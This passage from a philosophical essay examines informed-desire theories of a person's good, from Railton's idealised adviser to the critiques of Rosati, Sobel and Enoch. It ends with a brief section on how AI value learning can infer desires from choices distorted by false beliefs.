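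In practice, actualists and their opponents will usually give the same advice. On either view, a friend who knows the truth about the learned society should warn Clara before she applies if she is likely to discover it later and be ashamed. The two views differ if she would never find out and wouldn't mind having been fooled. The idealiser thinks the warning would save her from wasting money on something worthless to her, while Heathwood has to say that it might deprive her of something good.

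## What a fully informed self would want

Theorists who idealise desires define a person's good in terms of desires informed by the kind of knowledge that the thirsty person beside the polluted river lacked. Railton proposes such a definition, in the form of a procedure, to remedy the defect he finds in uninformed desires.

### The procedure and its relatives

The procedure starts with an actual person, A, and hypothetically gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete information about his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and knowledge of the laws of nature. He also stops making mistakes about the means to his ends. The result is an idealised person, A+. What is good for A is whatever A+ would want himself to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

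If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, several different lives would be equally good for A, and Railton sees no problem in that.

Other philosophers had already proposed similar definitions. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, groups Railton with Sidgwick, Brandt and the political philosopher John Rawls, and calls their theories "Ideal Advisor" views. Harsanyi's view is close to theirs. When he defended preference autonomy, he meant the preferences people would have after correction, which he called their true preferences.

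| | What the person gains | The question | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Accurate foresight of where every available course of action leads, fully imagined | What would they now want on the whole? | Their good on the whole |
| Rawls | The relevant facts and careful deliberation | Which plan of life would they choose? | A plan, which it is good for them to carry out |
| Brandt | The facts available in their day, which they picture vividly and repeatedly | Which of their desires remain? | Their rational desires |
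| Harsanyi | The relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | What would they prefer? | Their true preferences |
| Railton | Complete knowledge, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means | What would they want their actual self to want? | The actual self's good |

Murphy notes that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. For example, in 1900 nobody had established that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so a smoker's desire for them could have survived Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, whereas Railton's informed self would have known about the cancer. Loeb (1995) objects that if only the science of a person's own day counts, their good depends implausibly on when they live.

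Murphy also notes that only Railton asks about a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire.

### Why the informed self gives advice

Asking what the informed self wants for itself gives the wrong answers, though it would be simpler. Ana wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts, so it would be good for her to look up the times. A fully informed Ana already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. If Ana's good were whatever her informed self wanted for itself, looking up the times would not be good for her. Railton makes the same point about information in general. A+, the fully informed version of A, wants no more information because he already has it all, but he may still want A to want more.

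The difficulty extends to things that people want for their own sake. A woman may love detective novels for the suspense, while her fully informed self knows every murderer in advance and finds the books dull. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an informed self who has tasted many good wines and wants an expensive bottle. He wouldn't want his actual self to buy it, because his actual self has a less developed palate and would get too little pleasure from the wine to justify the price. So the informed self's advice has to suit the actual person.

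Railton's example is Lonnie, the sick traveller who craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, what would happen if he stayed that way, and how milk and clear fluids would each affect him. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. After weighing all this, Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. If clear fluids disgusted Lonnie so much that he couldn't keep them down, Lonnie-Plus would have to recommend something else.

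On this account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed observer might say that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, but the physical facts make the chance one in five, and the observer's estimate only reflects them.

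The comparison is limited because a physicist can specify which facts fix a rate of decay without mentioning anyone's opinion of it. The definition of Lonnie's good instead picks out the relevant facts, from the countless facts about him, by how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them. Lonnie's good is therefore indefinite if Lonnie-Plus's response is indefinite. Railton suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could make the imaginary adviser unnecessary, but he doesn't have such a theory.

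### The same facts, learned differently

Lonnie-Plus might respond differently depending on how he learned the facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) raises this problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, objecting that the same facts can be represented in many ways and that different representations can affect desires differently.

Suppose Tom wants a motorbike, and one rider in a thousand dies each year. He could read that figure, read that 999 riders in a thousand survive the year, or watch a film of a fatal crash. These might leave him with different desires, although all three are accurate. Requiring the most vivid presentation doesn't settle which one to use, because a film of a coast road at dawn can be just as vivid as a film of a crash.

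Even if Tom took in the facts in every form, someone would still have to decide how many minutes of crashes to show him for each minute of coast road, and the facts about motorbikes don't determine that. Presenting the facts in every form works better when the balance hardly matters. Lonnie, for example, will probably stop wanting to drink milk however he learns that it will make him feel worse.

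Railton himself raises a related problem in a footnote about whether A+ would have definite desires. He points out that people's desires do seem to respond in definite ways to small changes in belief. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps these small, predictable steps lead to A+. But this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference to the result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

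The order in which a person has informative experiences could affect what she ends up wanting. Suppose Priya, a medical student, is choosing between surgery and general practice. She wants each with an intensity of 6, and nothing she is about to learn will change her desire for general practice. Sitting with a family after a failed operation would halve whatever desire she has for surgery at the time, and meeting patients whose lives an operation has saved would add 4 to it. If she sits with the family first, her desire for surgery ends at 7 and she prefers surgery, but if she meets the patients first, it ends at 5 and she prefers general practice.

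If Priya meets the family first, her desire for surgery goes from 6 to 3 and then to 7, so she becomes a surgeon. If she meets the patients first, it goes from 6 to 10 and then to 5, so she becomes a general practitioner. She ends up knowing the same things either way. The order matters when the effect of one experience depends on how she feels at the time, but not when both add or subtract a fixed amount.

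Brandt's requirement of repetition may not solve this. If each experience kept its full force, Priya's desire for surgery would end up swinging between 4 after each grieving family and 8 after each grateful patient, with her desire for general practice always in between. Experiences usually lose some of their force with repetition, so her desire for surgery might well settle, but where it settled could still depend on which experience came first, when both were fresh.

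The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of indeterminacy in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. The essay examines the broader view that what people should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, which had been roughly his best guess about the nature of ethics. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, this view can't provide the privileged, authoritative standard that some people hope for. One such assumption would be that every order of learning leads to the same desires. Carlsmith thinks people can still choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical versions of themselves, but that they also have to create themselves actively rather than always trying to match an idealised self. On this view, Priya would have to decide which of two well-informed doctors to be, because her informed self can't settle this for her.

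An idealiser can accept some of this. If some informed versions of Priya prefer surgery and others prefer general practice, perhaps neither career is better for her than the other, but both would still be better than a job every informed version of her would hate. How much this concession weakens the idealiser's view depends on how many important choices are like Priya's, which nobody knows.

### Comparing lives from the inside

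Choosing between whole lives raises a further difficulty, because some facts about a life may be available only to someone who lives it, as Paul's examples of becoming a vampire or a parent suggest. If so, a fully informed adviser must know what each possible life is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no adviser can have this knowledge in the way the theory requires, and that the approach is therefore unworkable.

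The adviser might live all the lives in turn and remember them as she goes. But memories of earlier lives would change what the later ones are like. A fisherman's life on a small island feels different to someone who remembers twenty years as a film star than to someone who has known nothing else. An adviser who had been the film star first would never find out what the island is like for the fisherman.

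Induced amnesia might prevent this. The adviser forgets each life completely before beginning the next, and after the last one she gets all her memories back at once. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it. The adviser would remember the island as someone who has also been a film star, a nun and a soldier, so she might still misjudge it. Sobel also suggests that the process could drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but the adviser might then be too unlike the actual person for her preferences to be relevant.

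Even a sane adviser's recommendations may depend on which life she has just experienced. She may recommend prayer after living as a nun and adventure after living as a soldier. A person therefore has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Idealisers could combine their recommendations, and some writers on AI imagine a parliament of such selves, but any method of combining them would need its own justification.

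Rosati goes further and argues that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the argument using ice cream flavours. People can compare liquorice with peach because trying one doesn't change their other tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. People normally need to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

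Norlin thinks this does not prove that the adviser is impossible, since Rosati can only insist that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems. That seems fair, but the problems are serious enough to put the burden of proof on people who want to define a person's good by what the adviser would say.

A better reply is that the adviser doesn't need to be as accurate as the objections require. People often compare lives without having lived them. Nobody has to spend a year in a dungeon to know that a year as a librarian would be better, and an adviser who remembers both imperfectly could hardly get this wrong. Doubts about her memory matter more when two lives are both good and very different. Then a defender can say that the lives are roughly equal, or that the truth about which is better is vague. But if a small difference in how the adviser remembers the island could reverse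 her advice, she can't tell the fisherman whether he should have left.

### Why the adviser's opinion should count

Even if the adviser exists and has definite preferences, it is still unclear why they should determine what is good for someone who knows so much less.

Sobel imagines that a fully informed adviser with extraordinary powers might see her actual self's life much as a gifted person would see a future life with severe brain damage. She might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead, even if that self's life is going perfectly well. But she would be reacting to how much she herself would lose by changing places, and her reaction would be little evidence of how good the life is for the person living it.

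Railton acknowledges that A+ may be unable to set aside his desires about his own situation when he considers what to want in A's place. He calls this a "measurement problem". Giving people the knowledge they need to reveal their real interests may disturb their psychology enough to change what their answers reveal. He points out that even ordinary surveys have this difficulty, since asking people what they prefer tends to affect what they say. He thinks this calls for caution and a "perturbation theory", but doesn't justify scepticism.

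A thermometer slightly cools a small cup of hot tea, but an engineer who knows how much heat it absorbs can correct the reading. Psychologists who study surveys can make a similar correction by asking the same question in different ways. But nobody has observed what complete knowledge would do to a human being, so we have no basis for calculating the correction to A+'s advice.

The informed self may also lack goodwill towards the actual self. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this doesn't show anything about what is good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we should conclude that he has a perverse wish to make his actual self suffer. The definition can't simply require the informed self to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being,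 and well-being is what the definition is supposed to explain.

Railton's wording partly answers Sobel. A+ considers what he would want if he were to step into A's place, so he is like someone writing instructions for himself before an operation that will wipe his memory. He needs only ordinary concern for himself, and he has no motive to make the patient suffer. The answer is incomplete because a man may dread his state after the operation and still be quite content once he is in it.

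Rosati has a different worry, that people may not care about what their informed selves care about. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her informed self must be able to empathise with them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic self wants for her, just as the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self give a person who hates chocolate no reason to order chocolate pie. Shemmer adds that, on Rosati's account, so many changes of personality could introduce traits that the actual person would rightly find repugnant.

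Rosati isn't sure how much this shows. She allows that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the informed point of view addresses the concerns that made people seek it. In a related argument, she claims that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating a person's ideals as part of their system of motives. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser speaks for something she cares about, but this reply doesn't help if she has no such wish.

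These objections conflict with the original reason for adding information. Loeb thinks full-information theories owe their appeal to two intuitions, roughly that what is good for people should be able to motivate them, and that they should be able to get closer to it by learning more. He argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. Giving the adviser more knowledge makes her harder to fault for ignorance, but may also make her less like the person she is advising.

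Loeb's diagnosis seems right about the extreme case, but that doesn't mean the two intuitions always conflict. Lonnie already wants to settle his stomach. When he learns about dehydration, he only finds out how to do it, so he is better informed without becoming a different person.

### Advice that a person could accept

Shemmer asks what the informed self is hoping for when he wants his actual self to want something. His example is a man who dislikes bitter lemonade but is about to drink a glass of it because he thinks it is gin. If the informed self wants him to lose the desire to drink it then and there, he is hoping for an inexplicable change in the man's psychology, since the man has learned nothing new. If the informed self imagines that the man knows everything, the two selves become identical and the problem of the film times returns.

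Shemmer then considers an informed self who wants the man to acquire the desire after hearing that his informed self recommends it. This avoids the jolt but gives the informed self no standard for deciding what to recommend. In the only version Shemmer thinks is coherent, the informed self may recommend a desire only if it would be rational for the man to adopt it on hearing the recommendation. The man needn't understand the justification himself, as long as someone he has good reason to trust could.

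On this version, the informed self can only tell people how to get what they already want, or what they should want given their other goals, and only on the basis of facts that others could verify. He can warn Lonnie about milk, because Lonnie wants to feel better and a doctor can confirm what milk does. He can't recommend vanilla ice cream to someone who has only eaten chocolate, however much he enjoyed it himself, because his enjoyment isn't a means to anything the other person wants. He also can't base recommendations on private experiences, since nobody else can check that they feel as he says they do.

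Shemmer thinks this restriction conflicts with what most people believe about well-being. He imagines that he wants to see the latest Bond film, goes to it, and has a terrible time, wishing for something subtler and less violent. If he had wanted to see a drama and gone to one, he would have loved it. Most people would agree that the drama would have been better for him. But his informed self couldn't have justified recommending it, because he wanted to see an action film and the Bond film was a good one. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either the informed-desire theory or our intuitions about such cases.

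The example seems less damaging if a friend has correctly predicted his reaction to fifty films. Others can check her record, and he has good reason to trust her. Shemmer could reply that her prediction matters only if he wants to enjoy himself, though most people who buy a cinema ticket do. Shemmer could also say that relying on a constant desire for pleasure makes the theory circular, because desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. That would be a problem for someone who explains pleasure in terms of desire, as Heathwood does. Railton's definition doesn't require this, so he can treat enjoyment as a psychological state like any other.

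Railton also has an answer about the jolt. Lonnie-Plus can hope that Lonnie will at least act as if he wanted clear fluids, perhaps because the shop has no other drinks. Similarly, the man's informed self can hope that the man will put the glass down to answer the phone. This explains what the informed self wants without assuming what is good for the man, since the man already dislikes bitter lemonade.

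### A taste for music

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) raises an objection about things that are good for a person in themselves. In its example, David is miserable in a foreign country. He turns on the radio and finds only boring news, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is good for David in itself, and asks how anyone could know that an informed David would recommend the festival. Zhuang thinks Railton has three possible answers, all unsatisfactory.

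If nobody else can know, the theory relies on an unexplained personal desire. What is good for David is then just what David thinks is good for him, so the definition is circular.

If our knowledge of what a fully informed David would want comes from his already being a music fan, then his good depends on his present state of mind, but Railton wanted it to be independent of that. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.

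If David would want to go because becoming informed would make him a fan, the actual David, who may feel nothing about music, has no reason to go.

None of these answers is as bad for Railton as Zhuang suggests. Facts about David's constitution could explain why he would love music even if no observer had discovered them, just as people can have a blood type that nobody knows. Railton also wants a narrower kind of independence than Zhuang's argument needs. He requires that the facts about a person's good don't depend on whether anyone believes them or has good reason to, and a person's tastes can meet that condition even though they are part of that person's psychology.

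If the actual David feels nothing about music, his informed self has to consider what the festival would be like for *him*. Lonnie-Plus takes account of Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and David's informed self would do the same. It wouldn't send David to the festival if he would spend three hours in a field, bored and wet. But if he would be enjoying it by the second song, his present indifference is no more a reason to stay away than never having tasted pineapple is a reason not to try it.

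Zhuang's point about Lonnie is stronger. He suggests that we feel sure of what Lonnie-Plus would say only because nearly all of us want to be healthy, so we are guessing from our own case. The definition gives us no way to find out. It could still be true, but Lonnie's example makes it look easier to apply than it is. An outsider could know all about festivals and still have no idea what the informed self of someone with unusual tastes would recommend.

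### Smaller corrections

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about a person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept an account in which full information meant all that the person herself is capable of knowing. Murphy also suggests that a theory with a more modest requirement could escape Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

Telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated is a very modest correction. He can understand it without living anyone else's life, so he doesn't need amnesia or a chameleon's personality. It leaves his tastes and ideals unchanged and gives him no new abilities that would make him despise his ordinary life. He can check the advice with a pharmacist, and it serves a goal he already has.

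The problems of wording and order can still arise when a person learns only one or two facts. Lonnie would give up the milk whether he heard about his dehydration from a leaflet or a doctor, and whether he heard about it before or after seeing the 7-Up sign, but wording and order matter a great deal for Priya. A tutor could have her revisit both the grieving family and the recovered patients in a different order and see whether her preference changes. If it does, the tutor shouldn't claim that better information has revealed what Priya really wants.

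A small correction may also leave out facts that matter, a risk that complete information would remove. Marek would be misled if he learned about the floods at his cottage but not about the new flood wall.

A modest correction of desires works better as a method for identifying a person's good than as a definition of it. If Marek's good depended only on what he could find out, the hidden mine shaft under his kitchen would not count against buying the cottage. Railton's requirement of complete information avoids this result, but it again relies on a fully informed adviser, whose coherence Sobel and Rosati question.

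An idealiser might take a middle position and require all the facts that bear on the choice at hand, including those that nobody could discover. Marek would then need to know about the shaft, the river and the flood wall, but not what it is like to be a nun. This is probably enough for choosing between a cottage and a flat, but not between the fisherman's life and the film star's, because the facts that bear on that choice include what each life is like for someone who has never known the other.

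## Whether correcting desires is consistent with basing good on desire

Even if a fully informed adviser could exist and would give Marek a definite answer about the cottage, a desire theorist would still have to explain why anyone should consult that adviser. If wanting something makes it good, it is hard to see what was wrong with the desires Marek already had. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that most desire theorists have no good explanation.

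### The watch

Someone who uses a watch to tell the time can make it more reliable by charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. Enoch asks what would follow if it did, so that it was noon because the watch read noon. Nobody would then have this reason to service the watch. Any reading would be correct, because "that this is the reading would make it right".

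A desire theorist seems to be in the same position. If Clara's wanting the fellowship makes it good for her, her desire can't be inaccurate, and telling her more about the learned society only replaces one desire with another. If the news improves her desire, it must bring the desire closer to something, most obviously what was already good for her. But then her desires only indicate what is good for her, as a thermometer indicates the temperature, and don't make it good.

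Enoch presents this as a dilemma. Counting actual desires has a natural rationale, because it ties people's good to what moves them, but he thinks it gives hopelessly wrong answers. Idealising the desires gives better answers, but he argues that the only good reasons for doing so presuppose facts about value that don't depend on desire. Heathwood would reject the first part of the dilemma, because he thinks actual desires give the right answers once all their effects are added up. So the dilemma is mainly a problem for people who accept Railton's argument about ignorance but still want to base a person's good on desire.

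### Four reasons for idealising

Sobel, who defends idealising against this attack, finds four possible rationales in Enoch's paper. Only the first applies to the watch, and a desire theorist can't use it.

The second is that idealised desires give the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. For example, a list of everything that is good for Ana might be correct without explaining why any of those things is good for her.

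Sobel doubts that theorists idealise desires in order to get answers they already want. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, so Sobel argues that anyone trying to rig a theory would choose a more predictable procedure. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because a theorist needs to know the results in advance only for a few test cases, such as the polluted river and the untried pineapple, and those are easy to predict.

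The third rationale, from David Lewis, appeals to what people do when they are unsure whether something would be good for them. They try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires most when they know the thing well, as they usually do with food. Enoch accepts this description but thinks people behave this way because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of their desires. A woman who spends a week in a town before moving there would probably say she was finding out whether it would be good to live there.

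The fourth rationale is revisionary. A theorist can admit that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused and offer a replacement that keeps what is useful in it. Similarly, someone might decide that being red is just looking red to ordinary viewers in daylight. They can choose daylight because people agree more about colours in it, which makes colour words useful for sorting fruit, without supposing that daylight reveals some further redness in a tomato.

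Enoch concedes that his arguments do not undermine this rationale, so his stated conclusion is narrower than the dilemma suggests. Sobel points out that Railton, Brandt, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories as revisionary. The dilemma therefore does not apply to several of its most prominent targets, although they still have to show that their replacement is worth adopting.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith gives a further motive for idealising. He wants to allow that people can question what they should value and get the answer wrong. Idealising makes room for such mistakes by separating what people value now from what they would value under better conditions. But many procedures would separate people's current values from the ones they would have afterwards. A hypnotist could change what Clara values, and nobody would say this showed that her earlier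 desires were mistaken.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, offers a way to choose between procedures. He follows David Hume and Adam Smith, who thought that acting on uncorrected attitudes causes practical problems. To solve them, people learn to disregard responses formed in some circumstances and rely on responses formed in others. They treat certain points of view as ideal without assuming that there are truths about value beyond anyone's responses. Different problems require different ideal points of view. For example, a pop star may be admirable from an aesthetic point of view because of her inventive clothes, but not from a moral one if she is mean to her assistants.

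When it comes to a person's own good, it is hard to say what makes something a problem. If Lonnie's craving for milk is a problem because being ill is bad for him, the account assumes a fact about his good that it is meant to explain. A subjectivist would do better to say that the craving is a problem because Lonnie hates being ill. His actual desires then give him a reason to correct it. But this answer doesn't help with Clara if she never learns the truth about the fellowship and wouldn't mind having been fooled, because her desire causes no trouble that she cares about.

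### Tasting ice cream

Sobel thinks all of these rationales overlook the best one, which is that information shows people accurately what an option would be like. A desire formed without that understanding is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. Clara is excited about the fellowship as it used to be, but if she applies, she will receive the fellowship as it is now.

To show that someone can improve a procedure without knowing what result it should give, he describes a test to find out which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the taste of the first. Suppose Ben tries lemon straight after brushing his teeth and rates it 3, then rates vanilla 6. The next day, with a clean palate, he rates lemon 8 and vanilla 6. The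 testers could see that the toothpaste was a problem before they knew he preferred lemon. They could even run the test double-blind.

This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but a weaker answer to the point about the watch. A watchmaker can also service a watch without knowing the time, so not knowing the result in advance doesn't show that a procedure creates the fact it reports. An opponent could say that Ben liked lemon better all along and that the clean palate only revealed it. Sobel agrees that the test reveals existing facts, but he says they are facts about what eating each flavour would be like for Ben, not about which flavour is good or which he ought to prefer. Once Ben has tasted both flavours properly, his preference can still determine which is better for him.

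Sobel also mentions a simpler argument. If the function of reason is to find out what is true, then people who form their desires in light of all the facts are more rational, and counting the desires a more rational person would have isn't arbitrary. He sets this argument aside because most idealisers don't seem to have had it in mind. Williams required only that people avoid false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately, neither of which requires knowing all the facts.

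### Why a better-informed desire should count for more

Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He again starts by observing that philosophers who base value on people's responses usually privilege some responses instead of counting all the actual ones. He had already asked both actualists and idealisers to justify this in his 2005 paper. Donald Hubin, for example, counts only intrinsic desires, and Enoch thinks that restriction needs a rationale too. Heathwood's decision to count only genuine attractions would need one for the same reason.

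Sobel's proposal raises the same question. Accuracy is obviously a virtue in beliefs, because they are supposed to describe the world. It is less obvious why a desire, which isn't supposed to describe the world, should carry more weight when the person who has it has an accurate idea of its object.

Someone who votes for a crook because she thinks he is honest has still voted for him, whereas someone who marks the wrong name on a confusing ballot paper has, in a sense, not voted for the candidate she marked. Clara is more like the first voter, though Sobel's argument would be strongest if she were like the second. He accepts that people in her position do want the thing, and claims only that their desire doesn't respond to its true nature.

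Still, the comparison with voting shouldn't settle the matter against Sobel. Elections count uninformed votes partly because nobody would trust officials to decide which voters knew enough. A theory of what is good for Clara doesn't need officials, so it can treat her ignorance as relevant. Sobel seems to have shown that subjectivists can consistently idealise desires, but he hasn't shown that they all must, so Heathwood and Lin can continue to rely on actual attitudes.

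Much then depends on which desires subjectivists should start from. Enoch argues that subjectivists' own motives favour actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to suit and engage that person, and that person is the actual one, not an imaginary adviser. According to Sobel, Enoch admits that if this argument fails, idealisers can after all appeal to the better answers their view gives.

Sobel replies that Railton's concern about alienation doesn't favour actual desires. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it needn't find it alien. Parents appeal to this when they tell a child, "Try it, you might like it." Visitors to a town ask the locals about restaurants, and refusing to ask for fear of acquiring an alien desire would be very strange. People can also feel estranged from desires they already have. A man may hate his own urge to read his wife's messages,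 yet the starting point that Enoch considers natural for a subjectivist gives that urge the same standing as any other desire.

Sobel's reply is convincing about noodles and ice cream, but less so about an adviser whose knowledge has given her a new personality, because the actual person may well find the adviser's wishes alien.

### How much correction the argument allows

Sobel's rationale justifies some kinds of idealising better than others. It supports telling Clara what has happened to the society, because that changes her picture of the fellowship itself. It gives less support to Railton's requirement that the informed self reason faultlessly about means. A person can know exactly what winning at roulette would be like and still reason badly about how to win, as when he wants to bet on black because he thinks black is due.

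Sobel's best rationale for idealising desires also sets a standard that he doubts anyone can meet. He accepts that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't give people a perfect forecast of their options, and he argued in 1994 that no adviser could have such a forecast. He still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available, but says serious objections to them remain.

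Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealising go wrong by overlooking the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism does require people's favourable attitudes to be idealised, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Correcting a person's desires can play different roles, which are easily confused. Suppose Ana says she wants the job in another city, but she is exhausted and has just quarrelled with the cellist in her quartet. A friend might tell her to sleep on it, so that her considered attitude can emerge instead of her mood. This advice gives her no facts about the job. The friend might also describe the new office and its long hours, which could give Ana an attitude she has never had. A subjectivist can easily explain the first kind of correction, because it aims to discover what already matters to Ana. Enoch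 challenges the second kind.

### When several informed selves disagree

Priya's informed selves disagree about whether she should become a surgeon or a general practitioner because they learned the same facts in different orders. If none of them is better informed than the others, a subjectivist needs some way of choosing between them. This makes Enoch's challenge harder to meet, because if the theorist favours the version of Priya who would do more good, or lead the richer life, the theory seems to rely on a standard of value that doesn't come from Priya.

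One way to avoid this is to favour whichever informed self most resembles the actual person. But similarity is hard to measure. One informed Priya may keep more of her present desires, while another keeps fewer but keeps the strongest. The proposal also gives special weight to her current outlook, which was what needed correcting.

Another way is to let the informed selves vote, but the result depends on how we count them. Suppose three ways of learning the facts lead to surgery and two lead to general practice, so surgery wins three to two. If hearing two lectures in a different order counts as a different way of learning, each general practitioner might split into two, and general practice would win four to three. The selves might also have incompatible reasons for voting the same way. Even if a fair method existed, hardly anyone could work out the result or would feel much moved by it,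 which would undermine the connection with motivation that attracts people to subjectivism.

A third proposal is that a person's good depends on the advice of whichever informed self they would choose to be if they could survey all the candidates. Like a trustee, the chosen self doesn't have to follow the person's present wishes. People already reason a little like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person it would make them.

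Giving the final decision to the ignorant self that needed correcting is less perverse than it may seem, because by this stage every candidate is fully informed and has dropped the desires that depended on mistakes. Priya would be choosing only between a well-informed surgeon and a well-informed general practitioner. The proposal fits subjectivism better than an appeal to the richer life does. But it gives a definite answer only if Priya would choose the same self however she came across the candidates. If she would choose whichever doctor she met first, the original problem returns.

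### What makes Lonnie's drink good for him

Railton's position is harder to place in this debate. He holds that the reduction basis, rather than what a fully informed person would want, makes a claim about a person's good true. But his definition refers to those wants, so it looks like a typical target for Enoch.

His comparison with radioactive decay has three levels, and each has a counterpart in Lonnie's case:

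| | A sample of uranium | Lonnie |
|---|---|---|
| Present attitude | Someone's guess at the chance of a certain rate of decay | His craving for milk |
| Informed attitude | A fully informed person puts the chance at one in five | Lonnie-Plus wants him to want clear fluids |
| What makes it so | The state of the sample and the laws of physics | His dehydration, his tastes, how each drink would affect him |

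The facts in the bottom row explain the informed attitude above them, so Railton can give the answer that Enoch thinks desire theorists can't. Information improves Lonnie's desires by helping them track something that is already there, just as a new battery helps a watch track the time.

Railton requires a person's good to be independent of opinions about it, but not of what the person is like. Lonnie's tastes can therefore still help make clear fluids good for him, so correcting his desires need not imply that value is independent of desire.

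However, the comparison with decay leaves Enoch's question partly unanswered. Lonnie's craving for milk also has a reduction basis, made up of facts just as objective as those behind the advice to drink clear fluids. The facts that underlie an informed want therefore can't explain why they, rather than the facts behind the craving, determine what is good for Lonnie. Decay doesn't raise this problem, because nobody in physics has to choose between two chances of decay by asking which observer deserves more authority.

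Railton also prefers the informed want because it picks out something useful in explanations. Tad, for example, recovers sooner than Lonnie because his wants better match his interests. A critic can reply that dehydration is enough to explain Tad's recovery, and that a doctor could describe it without the idea of a person's good. The idea is more useful for explaining many cases at once, such as why people with very different illnesses, jobs and marriages find their lives more satisfying when they want certain things. Even then, its usefulness is a reason to adopt Railton's notion, but it doesn't prove that people already meant this by "good for me".

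So Railton avoids the dilemma partly by accepting one side of it. On his view, informed wants reveal a person's good but don't create it. Sobel counts a theory as subjective only if desires make it true that something is good for a person. By that standard, Railton's remarks about what makes such claims true put him at the edge of subjectivism, or just outside it, although other philosophers usually class him as a subjectivist. He keeps the idea that a person's good must suit their nature, but he can't say that clear fluids are good for Lonnie simply because Lonnie wants to drink them, or even because Lonnie-Plus wants him to.

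### What ignorance shows on each view

People who think value is independent of desire can easily accommodate Railton's argument from ignorance. They can correct mistaken desires without a special defence, and stop correcting them once more information would no longer make them more reliable. But the argument doesn't show that they are right about value. The sham fellowship seems not to be part of Clara's good, and Sobel's theory predicts this just as well as theirs does.

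For a subjectivist, the argument supports discounting desires that depend on a false idea of their object more than it supports adding new desires. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want it has no mistaken desire to discount. To say that pineapple would still be good for them, a subjectivist needs a positive reason to count desires that people would have if they knew more. Sobel offers one, and the actualist's appeal to future desires is another.

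The two sides disagree most clearly about people who are fully informed. Suppose a man knows everything about counting blades of grass and about the other ways he could spend his life, and still wants to count grass. Someone who thinks value is independent of desire can say that he is wasting his life, but a subjectivist who has no mistakes left to correct in the man's desires has to accept that counting grass is good for him.

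## How a machine can learn desires from mistaken choices

Satisfying people's desires, corrected or not, requires first finding out what they are, and often the best evidence is what people do. Engineers face this problem when they build AI systems to serve people whose aims nobody has written down. Value learning is the set of methods an AI system can use to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. A social network does a crude version of this when it decides what to show someone today based on the posts they opened last week.

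People's choices depend on both their desires and their beliefs, and some of those beliefs are false. A system that infers desires from choices without accounting for false beliefs will conclude that people wanted the results of their mistakes.

### The usual model of choice

Most methods start from a model of how people choose and work backwards. The model assumes that people tend to do what they expect to turn out best, with some randomness:

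P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

EU(a) = p(s₁)U(s₁, a) + p(s₂)U(s₂, a) + …

- *P(a)* is the probability that the person takes action *a*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities of all the available actions add up to 1.
- *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the ways the world might be, and *p(s)* is how likely the person thinks each one is.
- *U(s, a)* is how much the person values the result of taking action *a* if the world is that way.
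- *EU(a)* is the expected value of the action by the person's own beliefs.
- *α* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing what they expect to be best.

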